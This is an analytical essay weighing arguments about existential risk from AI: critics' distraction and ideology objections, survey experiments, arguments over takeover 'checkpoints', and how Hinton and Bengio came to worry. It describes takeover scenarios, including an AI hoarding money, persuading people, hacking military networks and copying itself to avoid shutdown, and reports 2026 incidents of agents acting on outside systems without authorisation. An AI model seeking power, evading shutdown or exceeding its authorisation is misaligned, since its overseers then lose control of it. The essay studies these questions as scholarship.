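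The best version of the distraction argument explains how the harm would happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't consider every danger at once. They give the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which make sense if the aim is to stop an AI system from escaping human control but could make the industry less transparent and help monopolies. Richards and his co-authors, three academics in Montreal and a vice-president of Google, object to making existential risk a global priority, but they do not want research on it to stop.

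They add that prioritizing existential risk may hamper work on known harms, whereas "the converse is not true". This is doubtful, because if money is limited, spending it on known harms leaves less for existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues observe that someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

### An experimental test

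Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about catastrophic risks, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

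The first study then asked participants to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second asked how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be, and the third asked all three questions. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

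| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5 scale) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5 scale) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

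If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception is the impact rating in the second study, which fell by almost half a point and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Its results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, though its participants were all American, while half of those in the second study were British.

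Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read, but they thought both kinds would have about the same impact if they happened. Anyone who seriously pictured the end of humanity would presumably rate it as worse than biased software, so some participants may not have taken the catastrophic outcomes literally.

Critics can fairly reply that the experiments were an easier test than their claim called for. Participants rated the risks and could give every one a 9, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. The first two studies also asked for rankings, which would force people to choose, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. Participants also saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is little compared with years of news coverage. Finally, the public's level of concern does not determine how governments or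 foundations spend their money.

The paper's title says that the narratives do not distract, but its results section says only that there is no "consistent evidence" that they do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones, which is closer to what she and Gilardi found. Some people concerned about long-term risk have made stronger claims. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Its writer complains that Hoes announced the paper with a post about "sci-fi doom", and reasons that any bias she had would have favoured finding a distraction. That supports her honesty, but her result still doesn't cover budgets or laws.

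The experiments also leave out people outside rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when wealthy parties in the global North frame AI's dangers as existential, they risk "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. The complaint is partly about who sets the agenda, which a survey of American and British readers can't test.

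Another group doubts that warnings of extinction hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. If they are right, talk of extinction may draw little attention away from other issues, but campaigners who want AI regulated would do better to talk about other subjects.

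### Money and laws

There is less evidence about governments. Swoboda and colleagues cite California governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a review by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

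These examples refute the idea that talk of extinction pushes present harms off the agenda altogether. They do not show how many more bills on deepfakes California would have passed if its legislators had not also debated catastrophe. Finding out would require comparing similar legislatures or funders that heard more and less about extinction, or looking for particular bills and grants that lost out. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be "some distraction", and conclude only that evidence of much distraction is missing. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but readers can check the evidence he and his co-authors cite.

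### Whether the warnings serve the companies

*Nature*'s editorial, as Price quotes it, also said that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine" benefits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. A writer for The Wire Science asks "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggests that it costs companies less to point to a hypothetical threat than to deal with harms they are already causing.

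This argument combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects. On the effects, Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. A company that tells politicians its product may kill everyone also invites them to regulate it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies instead played down the dangers of their products.

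A critic could answer that a clever company would support strict rules for future systems and none for the ones it sells now. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say that politicians have not gone along with it. Their main evidence is a single decision, Newsom's veto. The veto also fits the view that companies prefer no rules at all, since Newsom worried about burdening the industry.

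Commercial interest can favour either side. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, dismissed much of the talk of future AI capabilities as speculative, and *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* has a co-author who works for Google. Many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics with no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. An executive's financial interest is a good reason to give less weight to what they say, whichever side they take. But the strength of the argument about goals and control does not depend on which executives signed the statement.

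In Price's view, a good institution ignores attacks on motives unless the motives affect the credibility of the advice. They sometimes do here, because an outsider who relies on a chief executive's word that his company's next model could be dangerous has reason to ask what the executive gains by saying so. That question matters less when anyone can check the argument.

### Whether the warnings rest on an ideology

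In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an article on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the historical roots of these movements, and their subtitle links the bundle to eugenics and to the promise of utopia through AGI. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes the article as a map of the ideological origins of talk about existential risk.

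Longtermism matters most for AI risk. Bareis and colleagues define it as the view that the lives of all possible future people are more valuable than the lives of people now on Earth. Many longtermists would reject this wording because they usually say that a future life counts as much as a present one, and that there may be far more future lives.

Suppose that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a project would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a thousand. Counting future people, the project saves 10 billion lives on average, more than the present population. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8 million. Critics are right that counting future people can make almost any present harm look trivial. But 8 million lives is still a great many, so someone who cares only about people alive now would also have a strong reason to support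 the project if it really reduced the risk that much.

The five steps of the argument for risk concern what people will build, what goals it will have and whether anyone could correct it. They do not mention future generations or utopia. If the argument is sound and the danger is near, that danger threatens people of every ideology. An argument can have disreputable origins and still be right, so the history that Gebru and Torres trace does not show that any step is false.

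The history does affect how much weight to give the opinions of people worried about long-term AI risk. If many of them came to their view through the same few movements, they did not reach it independently, and their agreement is weaker evidence. This objection has less force against the thousands of conference authors in Katja Grace's surveys, because the surveyors contacted most of them only for their published papers.

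Thelot makes a related argument in *The AI Apocalypse*. Many religious traditions foretell chaos followed by peace, and Thelot argues that warnings about AI repeat this pattern. Thelot concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as an expression of old anxieties. The resemblance may help explain why people find the warnings gripping, which is a reason to check them with extra care. But it doesn't show that they are false, since fear of nuclear war fits the same pattern and nuclear weapons are real.

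### Studies of the literature

Bareis and colleagues have also done the most systematic critical study of academic writing on the subject. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of peer-reviewed research, and found 233 entries on existential risk or uncontrollable AI. After removing duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria, they had 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, looking at how it defined AI, estimated probabilities and dates, and treated the economic and political conditions for dangerous AI.

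Bareis and colleagues found many of the papers speculative. A considerable proportion tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, usually without evidence that this could happen. One suggested building humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs". Many gave numerical probabilities, which they say make guesswork look precise. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, energy, investment and political support.

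The last finding is the most useful, because a forecast that leaves out the supply of chips may be badly wrong about dates. Chalmers listed shortages among his "defeaters" but did not ask how likely they were. The finding about consciousness matters less, because a system can pursue a goal and resist being switched off whether or not it feels anything. Papers that assume machine consciousness are open to criticism, but the main argument does not need that assumption.

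The study has several weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues write "many" and "a considerable proportion" without giving counts, so readers cannot tell whether a fault appears in 20 papers or 60. They cover only articles in the two databases, which excludes books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and they accept that critics also seem to publish elsewhere. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has publicly attacked such fears and readers concerned about AI would not recognise him as on their side.

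A notice on the University of Fribourg's website, *AI going rogue* (2026), introduces the study with the words "Let's ask science." The study reviews how 81 papers argue, so it cannot answer whether AI will escape control. It can show that much of the peer-reviewed case is poor, and a sceptic may reasonably become more doubtful on learning this. Showing that the best versions of the case are also poor would take a closer study of them.

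### Whether the concerned read their critics

People who tell sceptics to read the literature should also read the sceptics. Bareis and colleagues say that disregard for counterarguments is "very salient" in the papers they reviewed. Swoboda and colleagues wrote their paper to take sceptical arguments seriously, but it has gaps too. They regret how little scholarly work makes the sceptical case, yet they cite a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad on distraction and omit his academic paper against the idea of an intelligence explosion. They also take Gebru's view from a news report and do not mention her article with Torres.

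Swoboda and colleagues treat the corporate-interest argument as part of the distraction argument, and test both by asking whether talk of extinction causes certain effects. They leave out the ideology argument, so their paper does not answer critics who think the warnings rest on longtermism.

The critics can be just as careless. A *Nature* editorial called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" and, as Price points out, dismissed serious researchers without comparable expertise on its own side. Richards and colleagues are more careful. They assume that most people raising the alarm are sincere, and regret that researchers have split into an "AI ethics" camp and an "AI safety" camp. They note that leading figures in AI ethics did not sign the 2023 statement or the letter calling for a pause.

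### Critics who attack the premises

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes the distraction argument and also objects to the case for risk itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises an early version of his journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He finds three fallacies in the doomsday scenarios: that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, that machines would have human desires and seek to preserve themselves, and that superior calculating power would bring unlimited control over resources and institutions.

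Each objection addresses a step in the argument. The second is the easiest to answer, because proponents derive self-preservation from having a goal, not from human nature. MIRI meant its example of a machine calculating pi to show this. The third is harder, because it is unclear how far cleverness alone would get a machine that needs people to mine its metals and run its power stations. Mueller also told Georgia Tech that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". Yampolskiy says much the same about sceptical AI researchers, so the point favours neither side.

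Richards and colleagues develop the objection about resources in most detail. They begin with the comparison between AI and humans, who drove less intelligent species to extinction, and argue that intelligence does not usually decide such cases. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species eliminates another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and they argue that current AI does none of these to people.

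AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and repairs. Richards and colleagues write that a superintelligent system would understand this and would protect humanity as people protect the plants that make their oxygen. It could kill people and survive only once the whole economy, from mining to chip factories, ran without them, and each stage toward that point would be a "checkpoint" at which people could stop. Access to weapons is another checkpoint, since an AI system can't use them without it.

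Swoboda and colleagues reply that relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the earlier checkpoint, before anyone builds such a system, is more promising, but doubt that people would recognise when to stop or agree to do so. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

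The reply about the pause is strong because it describes what companies did. The reply about later checkpoints depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If it means a system that can out-plan and out-persuade everyone, then almost by definition people could not stop it. Richards and colleagues could answer that a system using money and persuasion would still need people to dig, weld and drive, and that some of them would notice. But by their own argument, humanity is safe only as long as AI needs it. They concede that after full automation a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous, and they say very little about what goals it would have.

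They also suggest that AI researchers who really believed the risk was plausible would want to stop all AI research and outlaw the chips it uses, and most researchers do not. But about half of the respondents to Grace's latest survey put the risk at 10 per cent or more and were still working in AI. These researchers may be inconsistent, or they may think their own work makes little difference, but their staying in the field does not show that they consider the risk remote.

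Swoboda and colleagues assess another popular objection, which they call the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or gullibility, and that because people already have good reasons to reduce those failings, they need not spend much on studying takeover scenarios. The reply is that if every possible accident counts as a human failing, the advice amounts to avoiding disasters by not making mistakes, and somebody has to study the scenarios to learn which mistakes would be fatal. This reply is convincing, though both camps could support some measures that follow from the objection, such as better oversight of companies.

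### Doubts about runaway growth

Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion hypothesis. As Bareis and colleagues report, he takes it to mean that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until machines surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice. He finds this unlikely because the growth in computing power that followed Moore's law is ending, researchers have to work harder for each new discovery, and every route to better AI eventually meets physical limits.

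An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last, and designing the next generation takes r times as much work. Each generation then takes r/2 times as long to produce as the one before. If r is 1.5 and the first takes a year, the times are 1, 0.75, 0.56 and so on, and all the generations together take

1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 years

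however many there are. If r is 3, they take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and progress slows down. Thorstad's observation that discoveries are getting harder is in effect a reason to expect a high r. His evidence comes from research by people, and it is uncertain how well it applies to research by machines. But Chalmers had been disappointed that none of his commentators discussed this part of his argument, and Thorstad does.

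Thorstad says that the hypothesis involves extraordinary claims, which need "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". This is compatible with Price's rule that the bar for guarding against a terrible danger is low, because Thorstad is discussing what to believe, not what to prepare for. Somebody can think an intelligence explosion unlikely and still want a few people to prepare for one.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls existential risk a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble has inflated. It cites trillions of dollars of investment in hardware that quickly loses its value, with revenues lagging behind. A bubble would be a reason to distrust sales talk about superintelligence, but it would be weak evidence about the technology, since investors can overpay for something that works. Figures on AI revenue also go out of date within months.

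Even if Thorstad is right, the argument for risk can work without an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith's version barely relies on one. Slow growth would still affect the other disputes, because it would give people more time at each checkpoint Richards and colleagues describe, and a better chance to learn from systems that misbehave before they are powerful enough to do lasting damage.

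## AI behaviour since 2023 and experts who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, and for most of that time neither worried much about losing control of it. In 2023 both began to warn of existential risk. Both say the progress of the technology did more to change their minds than reading the case for risk. This suggests that experts had not dismissed that case only because they hadn't read it.

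### Hinton's reversal

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain.

Hinton changed his mind because of how computers share what they learn. He explains in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Geoffrey Hinton*, that engineers can run 10,000 copies of one neural network and show each copy different data. A network stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, so when one copy learns something, all the others can make the same adjustments. People can't do this because every brain is wired differently. They have to put what they know into sentences, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second,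 according to Bengio.

An example with round numbers shows how large the difference is. A network with a trillion connections, each stored as a 16-bit number, holds 16 trillion bits. At the speed of speech, passing them on would take

16,000,000,000,000 / 39 ≈ 410 billion seconds

or about 13,000 years. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second would do it in under three minutes. Nobody has to pass on a whole brain to teach someone a fact, so the comparison overstates the advantage, but it is easy to see why it impressed him.

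This is a reason to expect AI to surpass people, the second step of the argument for risk, but it has no bearing on what goals such systems would have. For the question of goals, Hinton relies on instrumental convergence. He gives the example of a person who has to get to an airport before returning to the United States, and argues that an AI system able to set such subgoals will soon find that gaining control helps with almost any goal.

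Geoffrey Hinton told WNYC Studios that he was "a latecomer to worrying about the risks". His interviewer, Joshua Rothman, added that Hinton had once thought the present level of AI might be 100 years away and saw no need to worry yet. In a 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that other people had recognised the danger 20 years earlier, when neural networks were so bad at vision and language that worrying about them outsmarting people seemed silly. In CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thought of AI safety sooner* (2024), he said that he doesn't feel guilty about his research, but "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier".

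In none of these remarks does he say that he studied the case for risk and rejected it. They suggest that he gave it little attention because he thought the problem was far away. He may also not have read much about it. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled his supervisor saying that "reading rots the mind" and explained that he likes to work out a problem for himself first. In neuroscience he seldom reads the original papers and relies on a friend who has "read everything". This may suit an inventor, but it means that outsiders can't assume he had read the literature on a subject outside his own work.

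### Bengio had read the argument

Bengio's case is harder for defenders to use. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019 and understood its argument about misaligned goals. The book made him more aware of the risk, but he still believed AI research was on a good path overall. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that society would benefit greatly from AI before then. He also thought such distant systems would probably work quite differently, which made it hard to design safety measures for them. That last reason is close to Holden Karnofsky's objection to early theoretical work.

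When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then did better at deliberate reasoning, although its basic design had probably not changed. Bengio had been working for over two years on a method that might give neural networks this kind of reasoning. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. As he read more about safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

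So Bengio had known the argument for years before he thought it urgent. Bart Selman, co-chair of the 2009 panel, had given a similar explanation for an earlier shift among AI researchers. Bengio reproaches himself for "looking the other way" rather than for failing to read the argument.

Bengio had been arguing about AI risk since well before 2019. David Krueger, one of his master's students in Montreal, describes the dispute in *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir posted on LessWrong. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Bengio said people worried because they read too much science fiction, and he played down the danger on Radio Canada. Krueger objected on the research group's mailing list, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio.

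Krueger best remembers Bengio's argument that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. That is a reason to doubt that size alone produces intelligence, but the case for risk does not claim that it does. Krueger reproduces one of his own emails and none of Bengio's, so readers cannot tell how good Bengio's other arguments were. Bengio was at least willing to discuss the matter, since he wrote 11 replies to Krueger, who was a student. In a later part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger says Bengio soon accepted that the concern was valid and that a few people should think about it, though Bengio still considered other problems more pressing.

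### Krueger on his colleagues

After ten years in the field, Krueger (2023) argued that AI researchers' general lack of concern had mainly cultural and historical causes. The essay, *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, also ran in *New Scientist* as *Facing AI extinction*. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and were working on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant, although in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

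He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he had once assumed that these researchers must have good reasons not to worry. According to the memoir, when he joined Bengio's group in 2013, he expected to find that they had such reasons, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. Mostly they had not thought about it. A few years later, when he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would politely say that this was cool and go back to talking about computer vision.

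Severin Field's survey supports Krueger to some extent, because most of its respondents did not know the safety terms well. But Krueger is not neutral. He entered the field largely out of fear of human extinction, and he initiated the 2023 statement on that risk. When a fellow student asked him over drinks what superhuman AI would do, he answered that it would "eat the earth". People who stare at someone for saying that may still have reasons to disagree.

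The essay also answers the objection that people will stay in charge because AI is only a tool. Krueger writes that many people might use a system that was 99 per cent likely to bring them enormous wealth and power, even if there was a 1 per cent risk that it would escape and kill everyone. If 100 people did so, and each system's escape were independent of the others, the chance of at least one escape would be

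1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The result shows how gambles that look attractive to each person can add up to a terrible gamble for everybody. It is not a forecast, because the 1 per cent is only an example.

AI researchers had dismissed an idea on poor grounds before, if Hinton's memory is right. In the Edinburgh interview, he says that when he was a student there in the 1970s, nearly everyone told him that neural networks were a waste of time and that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved it in 1969. Their proof covered only simple networks with one layer of adjustable connections. Researchers also believed for many years that bigger networks would get stuck on poor solutions, and by his account nobody tested this.

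Hinton contrasts these colleagues with Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who worked with him at Carnegie Mellon University. Newell also thought neural networks were nonsense, but he was not certain, and he was glad that a large department had one person working on them. Someone with little time to study AI risk could have taken the same position in 2010. Many ideas that experts ignored in the 1970s deserved to be ignored, and people tell the story of neural networks because the outsiders turned out to be right.

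### How much to trust these accounts

The press reports it when a famous researcher turns against his life's work but seldom when one becomes less worried, so a list of well-known converts can't show which way most people are moving. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, for example, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk, but the public knows them only by aliases. Surveys are a better guide. In Katja Grace's, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more rose by only a few points between 2023 and late 2024.

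People also revise their memories. In 2023 Fortune reported that Hinton had resigned specifically to share his concerns, while Brown reported that he gave his age and his change of mind as reasons. A year later Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. These accounts are compatible, but the emphasis changed. Between instalments of his memoir, Krueger corrected his claim that Russell began to speak about the risk after Bostrom's book appeared, because Russell had begun before then.

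Experts' remarks from the time support Hinton's and Bengio's later explanation that researchers were calm mainly because they thought human-level AI was far away. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called it "ridiculous" to discuss such dangers so early, since AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni accepted that the field would one day have to confront Bostrom's questions. He had written a brief paper on them decades before and decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively, so he had considered the subject more than his 2016 article suggests.

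The article also shows how wrong an expert could be about how far off an AI capability was. Tomaso Poggio of MIT had said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would take at least another twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw, which may be true, but it had done the task. Experts who ignore a danger because it is distant lose that reason if they have misjudged the distance by decades, even if they have learned nothing new about AI's goals.

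Bengio also writes that it hurts to think one's work might be destructive, so people look for reassuring arguments. This may well explain some of the dismissals. But Bengio himself had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and took months to adjust, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, and a sceptic could say that someone so shaken is also likely to misjudge the danger. Bengio admits that he probably has biases of his own and asks people on both sides to examine theirs.

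### What AI systems have done

Since about 2020, researchers have been able to observe alignment problems in working systems. Language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that users found hard to draw out, and getting the models to do what people wanted became commercially valuable. According to the third part of *Diary of a Doomer*, this practical need, rather than curiosity or fear of extinction, made alignment a major research topic. The usual attitude became to take the alignment problem for granted but deny that there was an existential risk.

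Researchers had thus accepted a mild version of the third step in the argument for risk, that a system may not do what its designers intend. But many of them meant a chatbot that ignores instructions or makes things up, and a person can work on that problem without ever considering whether a much more capable system would seek power.

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed more serious incidents, in which AI agents acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. METR also reported on such incidents.

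These incidents are evidence for part of the third step, because the agents did things that nobody had authorised. They also bear on the fifth step, because the safeguards did not prevent those actions. But the developers could still investigate and report what happened, so the incidents are not examples of systems that people can no longer correct. The incidents do not show that AI will far surpass people, or that agents with very different goals will all seek power. They also do not meet the crux in the 2023 project, which required models that could independently copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

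A sceptic can explain the incidents without accepting the argument for risk. The people running a test may have configured it wrongly, so that an agent crossed a boundary they thought was secure. Or the incidents may be ordinary security failures, in which a program had too much access and the remedy is to restrict that access. A sceptic can also say that the agents had no goals of their own and were only carrying out tasks people had given them.

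The last explanation is the weakest reply to proponents, because the paper-clip machine also carries out a task that people gave it. The other two are more serious, and evidence can test them. The sceptics' account will look better if agents stay within bounds in properly configured tests, and the proponents' will look better if agents cross boundaries they were clearly told about whenever doing so helps with the task. Even a badly configured test is some evidence about the future, though, since the people who will have to contain more capable systems also make mistakes.

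Some sceptics expected incidents of this kind. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that "quite annoying" machines and then "really grumpy" ones will arrive long before any truly malevolent ones. Schneier takes this to mean that people will see new security risks coming well in advance. The incidents of 2026 fit Brooks's forecast as well as they fit the warnings. Whether early signs of trouble make the world safer depends on how people respond.

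### Where experts stand in late 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Hinton and Bengio published a paper with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. People in such positions would be unlikely to sign these documents if they thought the subject wasn't worth discussing.

A signature is still poor evidence of what a particular person believes. Schneier signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then wrote that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". He does worry about catastrophe from AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and because a single flaw can affect every system of the same type, but neither reason requires a machine with misaligned goals.

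Yann LeCun remains the best-known sceptic among the pioneers of neural networks. According to Hinton, who is a friend, LeCun thinks people will always be in control because they will build AI systems to be obedient, which is a reason against the third step. Hinton answers that a useful robot needs some sense of self-preservation and the ability to create subgoals, and that these could lead it to develop desires of its own. LeCun could reply that a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger without developing any other desires. They disagree about whether AI systems will stay obedient as they become more capable, and neither has been able to test this on a system more intelligent than its makers.

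Like LeCun, Gary Marcus rejects strong claims about AI risk but is willing to argue about them. He did not dismiss Jacob Coxon's warning outright either.

Some critics now complain that researchers talk about catastrophe too much. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes the journalist Reisner's visit to the NeurIPS conference. Reisner noticed that Bengio warned of AI systems that deceive their creators but did not mention how fake videos already affect public debate. In a keynote, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked whether people were "having the wrong nightmares about AI". Ten years earlier, Krueger complained that the same research community would not discuss the subject.

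Politicians' advisers can be more dismissive than researchers. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Krishnan's remark is about timing, not danger, so it has the same weakness as the headline on Etzioni's survey.

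The claim that experts dismiss AI risk as unworthy of engagement fairly described many deep-learning researchers around 2014, if Krueger remembers them correctly. It does not describe the field in 2026, unless the many researchers who ignore surveys think very differently from those who answer them. About half of Grace's latest respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and prominent sceptics now give reasons for their views. This change suggests that more experts take the question seriously, but it does not show that the worried ones are right, because a field can study a danger carefully and find that it is small.

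### Testing the worried experts

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that counting experts who share the same human biases is a poor substitute for evidence. This applies to Hinton and Bengio as much as to the 2009 panel, so an appeal to worried experts has to pass the same tests that defenders apply to dismissive experts.

Hinton and Bengio are very good judges of what neural networks can learn, but they have no comparable expertise in how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous system. Their record on timing is poor by their own account, since both used to think human-level AI was much further off than they do now. Bengio's estimate moved by decades within a few months. After such a large change he should probably give a wide range, and his being 90 per cent sure of a 15-year window looks overconfident.

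The warnings from Hinton, Bengio and Krueger are not independent. Bengio cites a talk by Hinton as one reason for expecting superhuman AI. Krueger learnt about neural networks from Hinton's online course, studied under Bengio, and then initiated the statement that many leading researchers signed. Each may have checked the others' reasoning, but their three warnings are weaker evidence than three from people who had never met.

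Hinton often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He told the podcast that this was "just gut", and that he placed it between the confident views of LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky because both seemed extreme. But disagreement between two confident people does not make theLLM midpoint more likely to be right. In the 1970s, Hinton would have been right to ignore anyone who told him that the truth about neural networks lay halfway between his view and his supervisor's.

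Bengio compares the dispute to one between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and considered it conservative to play this down. Szilard considered it conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions. Physicists settled the question within a few years by building a reactor. But Krueger points out in his essay that no safe experiment can show for certain whether an AI system will kill everyone.
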